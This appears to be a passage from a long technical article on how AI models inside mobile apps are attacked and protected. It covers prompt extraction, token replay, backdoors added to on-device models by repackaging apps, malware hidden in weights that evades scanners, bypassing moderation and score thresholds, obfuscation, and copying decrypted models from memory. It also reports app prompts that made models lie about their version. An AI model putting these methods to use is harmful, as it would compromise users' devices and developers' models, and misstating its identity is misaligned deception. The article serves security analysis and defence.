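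The proof is usually a token such as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of text that typically identifies the user and gives an expiry time. The server signs the token, so changing either one invalidates the signature. If the token expires after an hour and is limited to one person's daily allowance, a stolen copy is of little use.

Developers often handle token expiry badly. When Gao and colleagues retried their recorded tokens after 90 days, those from 30 of the 136 apps still worked. Some tokens had no expiry time, and some servers did not enforce the expiry times that were set. One server accepted a one-hour token more than four months after it had expired. An app with over 100,000 ratings issued a token valid for 100 years.

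The researchers had notified all 282 developers by then. They report that 28% of the apps had fixed the problem and, in the paper's summary, that 72% remained exploitable. In their detailed results, however, only 66 apps, or 23%, still answered the replayed requests, and many of the others had gone offline or returned errors. The 78 apps counted as fixed include 51 that were rejecting tokens that had since expired, which may have required no repair. Only the other 27 had revoked a key or added a missing check.

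Even a well-made token gives little protection if anyone can get another one. Some apps give each new guest a few free questions, and LM-Scout's scripts requested a new guest token when the old one ran out. The server has to tie the allowance to something harder to create, such as a paid account.

Moving the prompt to a server doesn't make it secret, because users can still try to get the model to repeat it. Ibrahim and colleagues used specially worded questions to extract 34 of 58 server-side prompts (59%), compared with 92% for prompts added by the app. If the model runs on the phone, the prompt can't be kept on a server, since it must reach the device.

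### Whether a prompt is worth hiding

Good prompts can take a lot of testing, and a competitor who copies one skips that work. Ibrahim and colleagues treat prompts as proprietary information that could help someone build a replica of the service. After the Claude Code leak, VentureBeat made a similar argument about the whole harness. Its example was a design that rivals could now adopt, in which the tool keeps a short index of its notes always available to the model and fetches details only when needed. Secrecy also has some value for filters like Apple's, which are easier to evade once people know their rules.

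The opposing view is that developers should write every prompt as if it were public. Noles points out that OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of its harness. Axios thought the leak let competitors learn from Anthropic's engineering for free but wouldn't ruin the company. A developer who expects outsiders to read the prompt also has a good reason to keep keys and private data out of it and to enforce spending limits in server code.

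Users may also benefit from being able to read prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues found two apps whose prompts instructed the model to misstate its version. In one, the model was told to say it was GPT-4, but the request showed that the app was paying for the cheaper GPT-3.5. Other confidential instructions removed results related to competitors.

It is safer to write prompts as if they were public, because even prompts kept on servers leaked more than half the time. Developers can still keep them out of the client. If an app uses a cloud model, its access key has to move to a server anyway, and moving the prompt with it takes almost no extra work. The developer can then correct the prompt without waiting for users to update the app.

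## Altering the model, the code around it, or its answers

Anyone who can read an app's files can usually edit them too. Unlocking a premium filter may be no harder than making a driving app misread a stop sign, but the altered driving app can hurt other people only if it is on their phones.

A user who wants to bypass a restriction only needs to change their own copy of the app. They might skip a payment check, switch off a filter for indecent pictures or get past an age limit. They can edit the app's files or use instrumentation to change values while the app runs. This harms the developer, or whoever relies on the check.

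To harm other users, an attacker usually repackages the app. They unpack the archive, replace the model or edit the code, repack it, sign it with their own key and offer it for download. Android won't install the result as an update to the genuine app because the signatures differ, so victims have to install it from scratch. *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that attackers would use unofficial app stores, which rarely check what they distribute. Attacks that cause road signs to be misread or steal text messages normally require repackaging.

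Sometimes an app's own user wants its model to give a wrong answer. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) altered the models in 54 Android apps, including an attendance checker, a parental control app and an app that confirms a patient has taken their medication. An employee, a child or a patient could have a reason to fool these apps, and wouldn't need to distribute the altered app to anyone else.

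### Feeding the model the wrong picture

Before running a model, the app resizes and rotates the picture to fit the model's input format. An attacker can sabotage this step without understanding the model.

Sang and colleagues targeted ML Kit, a Google toolkit that gives apps ready-made functions such as face detection. ML Kit stores each picture in an object with its height, width and rotation. The researchers inserted code that changed these values when the app created the object, so that a detector expecting upright faces might receive them upside down. Many apps had obfuscated names in their code, so the researchers found where to insert the changes by searching for Android's own function names and the numeric codes for image formats, which the obfuscators had left unchanged.

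The researchers collected 517 apps with TFLite models, of which 320 used ML Kit, and inserted their code into 261 of the 320 (82%). They call this their attack success rate, although it counts insertions rather than model failures. In two example apps, face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working. They report that most of the apps they tested at random malfunctioned, but give no count or accuracy figures. In a separate test on Google's sample code, larger height and width values made detection slower.

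A victim would soon notice that a face detector never finds a face, so the method is better suited to users who want a filter on their own phone to detect nothing.

### Adding a hidden branch to the model

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears. Attackers usually create one by training the model on doctored examples. Li and colleagues instead attached a much smaller network to the finished model. The small network checks the same picture for the trigger, and added arithmetic then selects either the model's answer or the attacker's.

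Neural networks have no "if" statement, so the researchers built one from multiplication and addition. Let f be the model's own answer and t the answer the attacker wants. Let m be 1 if the small network considers the trigger more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. The altered model then outputs

y = m × t + (1 − m) × f

Suppose the original model scores a picture of a cat 0.10 for "dog", and the attacker has set t to 0.99. The output stays at 0.10 when the trigger is absent (m = 0) and becomes 0.99 when it is in view (m = 1).

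The small network had about 30,000 weights. To train it, the researchers took five photos of each trigger object and pasted them into 13,394 public images at varying sizes, angles and brightness. They tested it on photos from 30 volunteers, using an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask as triggers.

The backdoor fired on 89% of the photos showing the alert icon, 73% of those showing the mask and 58% of those showing the letter. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% overstates its reliability because it covers only the alert icon, the most effective of the three triggers, and also counts photos without a trigger on which the backdoor correctly did not fire.

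In normal use, five standard image classifiers lost only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and each prediction took less than 2 milliseconds longer.

Li and colleagues then ran an automated version of the attack on 116 apps from Google Play. Of these, 54 (47%) still worked after the tool replaced their models. Another 34 resisted repackaging, for example by checking their own signature and crashing if it was wrong. The tool couldn't decode the models in 18 apps, and the remaining ten had models with unsuitable inputs. In one altered app, a sticker on a stop sign changed the model's output to "no stopping". Another app, which reads out banknotes for people with impaired vision, identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

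Anyone who inspects the altered model's structure can see the extra branch. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* by converting the phone model back into a trainable one and retraining it on doctored pictures, which leaves the structure unchanged. Their trigger is a faint pattern that a separate network generates for each picture. They extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and report an average success rate 12.5% higher than DeepPayload's on the models they understood well enough to attack.

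A sticker works in front of any camera, but the faint pattern is computed for one particular picture, so an attacker would probably have to add it to the digital image itself.

### Hiding malware in the weights

An attacker can also hide an ordinary malicious program in the model. *MalModel* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024) spreads the program across the last few bytes of full-size, four-byte weights, because those bytes barely affect a weight's value. In one example, fixing the first two bytes keeps the weight between 0.03564 and 0.03589, whatever the other two contain. Code added to the app reassembles and runs the program when a detector modelled on DeepPayload's sees a trigger, such as motion blur.

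The tests covered seven malware samples and seven models. The three largest models lost no measurable accuracy. A 4.73 MB model carrying 2.09 MB of malware lost 0.35 percentage points, but putting 9.63 MB into a 16.4 MB model cut its accuracy from 63.55% to 0.2%. The method also depends on four-byte weights. Quantized models often use one byte per weight, which leaves almost no room for malware.

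The researchers uploaded the resulting apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Between 22 and 38 engines had flagged each original malware sample, but none flagged the apps that carried it in a model.

The attack worked on 24 of 58 apps (41%). In 18 of the 34 failures, the model had several inputs or outputs and the tool failed to find where to attach the trigger detector.

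Weights can't run by themselves, so the attacker must also change the app's code and persuade someone to install the modified app. An attacker who can do both could deliver malware without a model, but hiding it in one gives it a better chance of getting past scanners.

### Rewriting individual weights

Changing selected weights leaves no extra branch to find. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this an adversarial weight attack and notes that earlier versions relied heavily on gradients to choose which weights to overwrite. Models deployed on phones normally can't supply gradients.

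TYPHON, an attack published in 2026, is designed to work without them. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, TYPHON rebuilds the phone model in an editable form, calculates new weights without training, and writes them into the model. The altered model can perform worse in general, or contain a backdoor while still answering ordinary inputs correctly. The survey calls TYPHON the first practical attack of its kind on phone models, but gives no success rate or number of apps. The survey's lead author also led the work on TYPHON.

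The survey also acknowledges a serious obstacle to targeted changes. A model may have millions of weights, each of which can affect many answers, and the attacker has to find the few that control the behaviour they want to change without damaging everything else. Wrecking a model is much easier, since changing the signs of a couple of well-chosen weights can be enough. Missing gradients are also less of an obstacle than they were, because the converter built by Zhou and colleagues can usually restore them.

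### Changing the answer instead

All of this is unnecessary if the attacker can change what the app does with the model's answer. Suppose an app estimates from a selfie whether its user is an adult, and opens a restricted section when the score is above 0.8:

```
if (score > 0.8) { grantAccess(); }
```

A teenager takes a selfie and the model returns 0.35. There are four ways to get in:

| What the attacker changes | The edit | Result |
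|---|---|---|
| The score | Replace the model's answer with 0.95 | 0.95 is above 0.8, so the app grants access |
| The threshold | Change 0.8 to 0.1 | 0.35 is above 0.1, so the app grants access |
| The branch | Call `grantAccess()` without the test | The score no longer matters |
| The model | Add a branch or rewrite weights so that the model returns more than 0.8 | The original line grants access |

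The first three change a line or so of code and require no knowledge of the model. For the fourth, the attacker has to decode the model file, identify its inputs and outputs, build the change and test that the model still runs. Someone who can edit the code has little reason to do all this just to open one section.

Changing the model makes more sense when the attacker wants the app to behave normally for everyone except a person with the trigger, or when they can replace the model but not the code. Li and colleagues describe two ways the second case can arise. If an app downloads its model, an attacker who controls the network connection may be able to substitute another file. If the app keeps its model in shared storage, a malicious app on the same phone may be able to find and replace it. Neither attack requires repackaging the app, but the attacker still needs access to the victim's connection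 or phone.

Ibrahim and colleagues got past moderation in four chatbot apps without altering the moderation model, because the apps themselves determined whether to act on its output.

The same weakness matters more when a server relies on a check made on the phone. Li and colleagues altered a face authentication app so that it identified anyone holding a handwritten sign as a chosen person. If the app only unlocks data on the owner's phone, an attacker has to replace the model on that phone. But if the app sends a server the message "face matched", an attacker may be able to forge that message from their own phone. The same applies to age estimates and to liveness checks, which test whether the camera is pointed at a live person or a photograph. The message "passed" doesn't prove that any model ran, so the server has to repeat the check itself or require attestation, which is signed evidence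 about the app and device.

Researchers have paid little attention to forged answers. Huang and colleagues include a model's outputs among the things a secure system should protect from tampering, but none of their five families of attack consists of changing those outputs. Sang and colleagues leave altering the output probabilities to future work. One likely reason is that editing a comparison is too simple for a research paper. As a result, the published success rates mostly describe the more difficult attacks and don't measure how many apps would accept a forged answer.

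### Reaching a victim

Huang and colleagues doubt that many of these attacks would work outside the laboratory. Attackers often need to control the model's input or get a repackaged app onto the target device, and the survey describes both as impractical and detectable once an app has been released.

That objection is weak when users attack their own copy. For the stop sign attack, though, the driver must already have installed the altered app, which is much harder to arrange than putting a sticker on the sign. The success rates of 47% for DeepPayload and 41% for MalModel measure the share of apps the tools could alter, not how many people would install the altered versions.

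Some attackers can target other people without repackaging an app. Guyomard and colleagues only had to send altered pictures to a phone running the genuine SafetyCore model.

An attacker can also tamper with a model before a developer builds it into an app. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that hides a backdoor in a full-size model. The backdoor has no effect until somebody converts the model to 8-bit weights, a routine step in preparing it for phones, so tests on the original model would miss it. The attacker would have to persuade a developer to adopt the model. The official app store would then distribute the backdoor in the genuine app, signed by the developer.

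## Obfuscating .NET, Java, Android and JavaScript code

An attacker who wants to lower the threshold in an age check must first find it among thousands of decompiled methods. Code obfuscation slows that search by rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. An obfuscator usually does this automatically as a step in the release build. *Obfuscation technologies of high-level source code using artificial intelligence* (Golovko, Savenko and colleagues, 2024) places this step after compilation for C# and Java, so the tool rewrites the intermediate code and the developers' source stays readable.

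### Three changes to one short method

Suppose the photo app has a Windows version written in C#. It runs its filter for indecent pictures with ONNX Runtime, a free inference engine from Microsoft. One method loads the model, checks the score and builds the chatbot's prompt:

```
string SuggestEdits(Photo photo) {
    var model = new InferenceSession("filter.onnx");
    float score = ReadScore(model.Run(photo.ToInputs()));
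    if (score > 0.8f) return "Photo blocked";
    return AskChatbot("Suggest at most three edits.", photo);
}
```

`InferenceSession` is ONNX Runtime's name for a loaded model. A decompiler recovers almost exactly this text from an unprotected build, so an attacker can immediately see where the model is, which scores block a picture and what the prompt contains.

Renaming replaces the developer's names with short, meaningless ones. The decompiler now produces this:

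```
string a(b c) {
    var d = new InferenceSession("filter.onnx");
    float e = f(d.Run(c.a()));
    if (e > 0.8f) return "Photo blocked";
    return g("Suggest at most three edits.", c);
}
```

The original names are no longer in the app, so no tool can restore them. But the three text strings make the method's purpose obvious.

String encryption deals with those. The obfuscator stores each piece of text in encrypted form and adds a routine, here called `h`, that decrypts it just before use:

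```
string a(b c) {
    var d = new InferenceSession(h(17));
    float e = f(d.Run(c.a()));
    if (e > 0.8f) return h(18);
    return g(h(19), c);
}
```

Searching the app for "Suggest at most" now finds nothing. However, `h` and its key ship with the app, so an attacker can run `h` on every number or record what it returns while the app is in use. Recording the app's network traffic still reveals the prompt.

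Control-flow flattening hides the order of the steps. The obfuscator cuts the method into blocks, makes each block a case in one large switch statement, and adds a variable that selects the next block:

```
string a(b c) {
    InferenceSession d = null; float e = 0; int s = 4;
    while (true) switch (s) {
        case 1: return g(h(19), c);
        case 2: e = f(d.Run(c.a())); s = 5; break;
        case 3: return h(18);
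        case 4: d = new InferenceSession(h(17)); s = 2; break;
        case 5: s = e > 0.8f ? 3 : 1; break;
    }
}
```

The method starts at case 4, continues with 2 and 5, and ends at 3 if the filter blocks the picture or at 1 if it doesn't. A patient reader can trace five cases by hand, but in a method with hundreds of them, any block might seem to follow any other. Quarkslab explains that some obfuscators also calculate the next case with an expression that is hard to evaluate without running the program, though an attacker who runs it can record the order of the cases.

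### Fake branches, disguised arithmetic and private instruction sets

An opaque predicate is a condition that looks as though it could go either way but always has the same result. An obfuscator could use one to add a false limit to the photo filter:

```
if (x * (x + 1) % 2 == 0) limit = 0.8f; else limit = 0.3f;
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is always even and the app never uses 0.3. Someone who misses this has to consider both limits. The unused branch can also contain a subtly broken copy of the real code, which takes longer to rule out than obvious junk.

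Mixed boolean-arithmetic expressions disguise calculations by combining ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual binary digits. Quarkslab gives this replacement for a simple addition:

x + y = (x ^ y) + 2 × (x & y)

The symbol ^ compares the binary digits of two numbers and gives 1 where they differ, which is the same as adding them without carrying. The symbol & gives 1 where both have a 1, which is where carries occur, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left. With x = 5 (binary 101) and y = 3 (binary 011), x ^ y is 6 and x & y is 1, so the result is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8.

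Applying such rules repeatedly can turn one addition into a page of symbols. Programs that simplify algebra struggle with the mixture, but specialised tools such as CoBRA (2026) can undo much of it. The technique works on whole numbers, so it suits the variable `s` in the flattened method better than the filter's decimal score.

With virtualization, the obfuscator invents a private instruction set, translates the chosen method into it, and adds an interpreter to run the result. The line that compares the score with 0.8 might become numbers such as 23, 7, 41, 9. A decompiler shows the interpreter but not the comparison. To recover the comparison, an attacker has to work out what each number means, and the meanings can change with every release.

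Interpreting instructions this way is slow. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) puts the slowdown at roughly tenfold for each layer of interpretation. That matters little for a comparison that runs once per picture, but it would matter much more for code that prepares every pixel.

Tools can partly reverse virtualization. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) presents VMPredator, which simplifies programs protected with VMProtect, a commercial product. It works from a record of the instructions that ran, and the researchers checked that the simplified version was logically equivalent to the original code. Samples of 20 instructions took 194 seconds on average, so a full-sized method could take far longer.

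An earlier tool failed to finish some of the same samples in the time allowed. It was designed for interpreters that return to a central loop after each instruction, whereas this version of VMProtect jumps directly from one instruction to the next. A protection company can therefore delay analysis by redesigning its interpreter, until someone writes a new tool.

Packing encrypts a program's code as a whole. A packed Android app contains a small loader and the encrypted code, so anyone examining the archive can read only the loader's code. When the app starts, the loader decrypts the rest and passes it to Android's class loader. The decrypted code then sits in memory, where an attacker can copy it. Some products make this harder by restoring each method only when the app is about to call it.

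### Names an obfuscator has to keep

`InferenceSession` and `Run` appear in every version of the photo app's method because they belong to a separate library, ONNX Runtime. Code in .NET refers to a separate library's classes and methods by name, so if the obfuscator renamed these two only in the app, the app could no longer find them.

Collberg and colleagues noticed the same weakness in Java, where calls to the standard library keep their names and give an analyst useful clues. In an AI app, those clues lead directly to the model. An attacker who searches the decompiled code for `InferenceSession` may find a single call, whose argument is the location of the model file. Following the value that `Run` returns then leads to the score and the limit. Sang and colleagues found their targets in obfuscated apps in much the same way.

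On Android, an obfuscator can rename an engine's Java classes if they are part of the app. But most engines do their calculations in a native library, and Java normally finds native functions by names built from the class and method names, so those names have to stay unchanged. The library's filename can also identify the engine.

The developer also has to exempt other names from renaming. Android starts an app's screens by the class names listed in its manifest, and a library for other programmers needs a stable public interface. Many programs also use reflection, which finds a class or method at run time from a name stored as text.

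Collberg and colleagues suggested that developers could replace standard library classes with their own versions, which makes the program larger. Developers of an AI app could similarly build an open-source engine into the app under new names. That removes the easiest clue, but the engine still has to open the model file.

Renaming, string encryption and flattening obfuscate the photo app's code but leave `filter.onnx` unchanged in the app's folder. Anyone can still load it into their own copy of ONNX Runtime without reading the code. Obfuscating SafetyCore's code, for example, would hardly have hindered the Skyld researchers in finding its model and working out its purpose.

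Obfuscation can protect the developer's own code around the model, such as the score limit, input preparation and the check for a paid account.

### Tools for each platform

For .NET, PreEmptive and other companies sell tools that rename classes and methods, encrypt text and rearrange the control flow.

Microsoft also offers native ahead-of-time compilation, which turns the whole program into machine code before it ships. This leaves no intermediate language for a .NET decompiler to read, so attackers have to use decompilers for native code, which are less exact. The compiled program still contains its text strings and, unless the developer turns this off, the method names needed for error reports. The compiler must know in advance which code the program will need, so the program cannot load new .NET components later and can use reflection only in limited ways. Microsoft designed this mode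 mainly to make programs smaller and faster to start.

Android's standard build system includes a basic obfuscation tool, R8, the successor to ProGuard. It removes unused code, renames what remains and merges some short methods into the code that calls them. According to Collberg and colleagues, merging methods is hard to reverse because it leaves little trace of how the code was originally divided. But R8 doesn't encrypt strings or flatten control flow, so the photo app's prompt and score limit would stay readable.

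Commercial products such as DexGuard and DexProtector add stronger protections. For native libraries, developers can use O-LLVM, a free modified compiler that obfuscates code during compilation.

Obfuscators can also exploit Java bytecode's jump instruction, which can reach almost any point in a method and has no equivalent in Java source code. They can insert jumps that Java source can't express, and a decompiler must then produce convoluted code or fail. Android limits this technique by checking bytecode before running it, so the altered code must still follow the platform's rules.

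JavaScript obfuscators do more than minify code. In an example from *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether x equals y becomes a call to the function `VuwWxy['mZikr']`. Obfuscators have to keep the names of browser functions, including `fetch`, which may be used to download the model.

Moving the sensitive code to WebAssembly makes it harder to read, but the page must still download the model file and hand it over.

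### Potency, resilience, cost and stealth

Collberg and colleagues proposed judging each transformation by its potency (how much it confuses people), resilience (how well it withstands automatic tools) and cost (how much it slows the program). They later added stealth as a fourth criterion.

They defined potency with a formula. If E(P) is a measure of the original program's complexity and E(P′) is the same measure after obfuscation, then

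potency = E(P′) / E(P) − 1

One common measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a method. The photo app's method has one condition and therefore two paths. Adding two opaque predicates raises the count to four, which gives a potency of 4/2 − 1 = 1.

The formula treats a useless predicate the same as a good one. For example, `if (5 == 2)` adds a path, but a simple program can delete it. Collberg and colleagues therefore also measured resilience, which combines the work of writing a tool to undo the transformation with the time and memory the tool needs. Renaming gets the highest rating, "one-way", because it discards the original names.

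Cost is the extra time and memory the obfuscated program needs. It ranges from "free", where the extra is fixed regardless of the task's size, to "dear", where it grows exponentially with the task's size.

Stealth is how well the added code blends in with the rest. A decryption routine that the app calls from 500 places is easy to spot, and an attacker can follow those calls to every string the developer encrypted.

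Potency, resilience and stealth are still standard terms, but *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) found no generally accepted way to define or quantify them, partly because an attacker can reach the same goal in so many ways. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) criticises the differing ways researchers have interpreted the terms and proposes a replacement. A vendor's claim of high resilience therefore means little unless the vendor says which tools it tested against.

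### Experiments with human analysts

Potency is how much harder an obfuscation makes code for people to understand, but few researchers test it on people. *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* (Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 571 papers on software protection, only 21 of which reported studies with human subjects. Professional reverse engineers are expensive and hard to recruit, so most experiments rely on students.

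*A family of experiments* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five tests of code obfuscation with 74 students. The students had a debugger and decompiled Java code for a racing game and a chat program, each a little over 1,000 lines long. In some tasks they had to find something in the code, and in others they had to change it, for example to give a racing car unlimited fuel. The table shows the results of the change tasks in the three experiments that compared obfuscated code with plain code.

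| Students | Protection | Correct changes, plain code | Correct changes, obfuscated code | Average minutes, plain | Average minutes, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| 22 PhD | Renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 16 master's | Opaque predicates | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Across the first two experiments, renaming cut the success rate from 86% to 53%. It didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers to the finding tasks, but those answers took about two and a half times as long. The average times include only successful attempts, so they leave out everyone who got stuck.

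Opaque predicates slowed the changes without making them fail more often. They also lengthened the game from 1,215 lines to 3,783 and the chat program from 1,030 to 3,642, while renaming added no lines.

Ceccato and colleagues concluded that simple renaming hinders attackers more than opaque predicates do, but their evidence is mixed. In the two experiments that compared the techniques directly, success in the change tasks didn't differ significantly. Renaming did slow one group of bachelor's students on the finding tasks, which took an average of 33 minutes with renaming and 18 with opaque predicates.

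The comparison was also somewhat unfair to opaque predicates. The available tools produced bytecode that made decompilers fail, so the researchers used a version that decompilers could handle. A real attacker might also have struggled to get any readable code.

Averages also matter less if one successful attacker can share the result with everyone. One PhD student working with renamed code gave the racing game unlimited fuel in a recorded time of less than a minute. Changing the same game to let cars take a shortcut took the fastest student ten minutes with renamed code and one minute with plain code.

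More recent work suggests that renaming doesn't always make code harder to understand. Nguyen and colleagues asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions, using only pencil and paper. For JavaScript, the share of correct answers fell from 43% with the original code to 21% with renaming, 26% with altered control flow and 16% with both. For Python, it rose from 38% with the original code to 53% with renaming and 48% with both.

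The researchers suggest that the original Python names encouraged people to guess, while meaningless names made them trace the code. That is possible, but each of these percentages comes from only 47 to 67 answers. Even the "original" versions had neutral function names, so they lacked perhaps the most helpful clue. Participants spent an average of 140 seconds on a question with original code and about a minute longer on one with obfuscated code.

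Obfuscating data can also slow attackers. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (2017), 15 master's students attacked C programs in which several variables had been merged into one. Their success rate didn't change significantly, but they completed only a sixth as many successful attacks per unit of time. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in success rate.

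Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on combining techniques in *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs Protected with Obfuscation*. They gave 152 master's students C programs with flattened control flow, some of which also had opaque predicates hiding the variable that selects the next block. They report that measured complexity correlated with the chance of a successful attack, which supports Collberg's approach to potency. They also cite an earlier experiment in which source-code measures poorly predicted how long attacks on compiled programs would take.

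Attackers can use deobfuscation tools to reduce some of the delay that obfuscation causes. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (2025) tested JSIMPLIFIER, a JavaScript deobfuscator, with nine people ranging from undergraduates to professional security researchers. Each analysed six samples, some obfuscated and some processed by JSIMPLIFIER or an older tool. JSIMPLIFIER cut analysis time by about half and improved accuracy at every level of experience.

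All of these experiments measured how well people understood or changed code, so the delays they found would not apply to someone who only wants to copy `filter.onnx`.

### What obfuscation costs the developer

Obfuscation can break a program in ways that are hard to notice before release. Suppose the photo app reads the text "PremiumFilter" from a settings file and uses reflection to find the class with that name. If the obfuscator has renamed the class to `q`, the lookup fails, but only when a user opens that feature.

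Renaming can also break requests to a cloud model, because many apps build these requests automatically from the names of fields in the code. For example, if the obfuscator renames the field that limits the length of the reply, the provider may reject the request or ignore the limit.

Developers prevent such failures by listing the names that the tool must keep. Finding the right ones takes testing, so developers may be tempted to exempt a whole package instead, which would leave all its names readable.

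Renaming also makes crash reports harder to read. An error that would have shown the name `SuggestEdits` now shows only `a`, and the app may contain hundreds of methods called `a`. Renaming tools can therefore produce a mapping file that links the new names to the old ones. The developer needs the right file for every release still in use and must keep them all private. Publishing one by mistake would undo the renaming, much as the source map did for Claude Code.

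PreEmptive recommends obfuscating only the most sensitive code and testing the protected build itself. It warns that too much obfuscation can slow the app, complicate the build and make faults harder to diagnose. For AI features, it adds that staff must still be able to investigate incidents and explain how the app reached a decision. The advice is credible because PreEmptive sells protection and would presumably benefit from recommending more of it.

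### How many Android apps use protection

Most Android apps don't use any of the stronger techniques. In a 2025 paper, which Quarkslab summarised in 2026, Blazquez and Tapiador searched for the signatures of 28 protection products and found at least one in 96,169 of the 2,450,338 apps they could analyse, or about 4%. They didn't count R8's renaming.

Of these apps, 50,664 had packers, 45,320 had obfuscators, and 185 had protectors, which combine several techniques. These numbers add up to the total even though some apps use more than one of these, so the total may count a few apps twice.

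The 4% figure also depends heavily on which apps the researchers collected. About 1.45 million came pre-installed on phones, and almost none of those had protection. Leaving them out would raise the share to roughly 9%. But the rest include malware samples and apps from Chinese stores, where protection is far more common:

| Source | Packed | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 0.59% | 2.65% |
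| Huawei AppGallery | 43% | 21% |
| Qihoo 360 | 40% | 22% |
| Baidu | 25% | 57% |
| Pre-installed apps | 0.03% | 0.25% |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the search could detect only products that had a signature. It would have missed protection that a company built for itself. If the signatures cover Chinese products better, that might also explain part of the gap between Chinese stores and Google Play.

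On Google Play, obfuscation was more common in finance apps (7.07%) and games (5.71%), whose developers have reason to fear fraud and cheating. Its use has also grown over the past decade. Even so, ordinary apps on Google Play usually have no protection stronger than renamed classes.

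## Encrypting the model, and capturing it once it is decrypted

Code obfuscation leaves `filter.onnx` readable, so a developer who wants to protect the model itself may encrypt the file. Developers usually use AES, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. An AES key has at least 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. That is too many to guess, so attackers look for the key, or for the model after the app has decrypted it.

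### From the build to the first answer

The developer encrypts `filter.onnx` during the release build and includes the encrypted file in the app. Anyone who unpacks the app finds a file that no inference engine can load. When a user opens a picture, the app obtains the key, decrypts the file into memory and passes the model to ONNX Runtime, which uses the weights to calculate a score.

Encrypting the model leaves two weak points, because the key has to reach a device the attacker may own and the engine needs readable weights in memory. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers, could in principle keep the weights hidden throughout. But Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) retested published attacks and defences in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, and they consider homomorphic encryption far too slow for real applications.

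Ordinary encryption is cheap by comparison. On a Pixel 6 phone, they decrypted a 1 MB file with AES in about 0.02 seconds.

### Where to keep the key

The easiest place to store the decryption key is in the app's own code, but an attacker can recover it like any other string hidden there. Every copy of the app also contains the same key, so one person who finds it can publish it for everyone else.

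The app can instead calculate the key from other data, such as its package name and the certificate that signed it, so that searching the files won't reveal the key. However, an attacker has the same data and can read the calculation in the decompiled code, or run the app and record the key it calculates. A key based on the certificate does make repackaging harder, because the attacker's copy has a different certificate and calculates the wrong key unless they also insert the original value.

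Many phones have a hardware keystore, a protected component that holds keys and uses them for apps without revealing them. Each phone has different keys, but an app store normally sends everyone the same model file, so a developer would typically encrypt the model with one key and have a server encrypt that key separately for each phone. The keystore decrypts the model's key and returns it to the app, where an attacker can copy it.

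A server can also hold the key and send it only after checking, for example, that the user has paid or that attestation shows the app is unmodified. The developer can then refuse suspicious devices and change the key with each release, but can't take back a key that a device has already received. An app that works offline also has to store the key on the device.

Companies that sell models charge more for licences that leave them with less control. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) quotes prices from Face++, a Chinese supplier of face recognition. A licence for offline use on any number of devices cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year, while a licence for up to 10,000 devices that each had to register online cost $10,000. Some suppliers' software checked a licence file before decrypting the model, but developers shipped that file unprotected. The paper reports 60 cases in which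 different companies' apps contained the same licence, including one licence shared by twelve companies.

### Building the key into the decryption code

An attacker who watches ordinary AES code run can copy the key from memory. White-box cryptography tries to prevent this by merging the key into the code so that the key never appears as a separate value.

AES repeatedly combines a byte of data, x, with a byte of key material, k, and looks up the result in a public table, S. For a fixed key, the developer can calculate the result for all 256 values of x in advance and store them in a new table:

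T(x) = S(x ^ k)

As before, ^ gives 1 wherever two binary digits differ. The program now needs T but not k. This alone doesn't hide k, because T(0) = S(k), and anyone can look up S(k) in the public table S and read off k. The designer therefore applies a secret scrambling to each table's output and builds the reverse scrambling into the next table. Ideally, no table then reveals its part of the key.

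White-box encryption designs have a poor record. Chow, Eisen and colleagues proposed the first white-box version of AES in 2002, and Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi showed how to recover its key in 2004. In 2016, Bos, Hubain and colleagues presented an attack that requires little knowledge of the design. They recorded the values a program handled while encrypting many inputs, then used statistics to find the key that best explained them. In a public contest in 2017, competitors extracted the keys from all 94 AES programs entered, and the most durable one lasted 28 days.

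An attacker can get the model without the key by running the entire decryption routine as it is, or waiting for the app to run it, and copying the output. Hiding the key for four weeks might be long enough if it changes every two weeks, but that doesn't prevent this attack.

### Copying the model from memory

Sun and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how many apps encrypt their models and how well the encryption works. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained models. To detect encryption, they measured how unpredictable each file's bytes were, on a scale from 0 to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones almost exactly 8.

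In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the models had no encryption. The share was much higher on Google Play (74%) than in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant (34%).

The researchers then ran some of the apps with encrypted models on their own phones. They instrumented the functions that apps call to free memory. If a block was large enough to hold a model, their tool saved its contents just before the app freed it. By then the app had decrypted the whole model, and many apps hadn't erased it. The paper lists 15 captured models, 12 of which came from memory the app was about to free.

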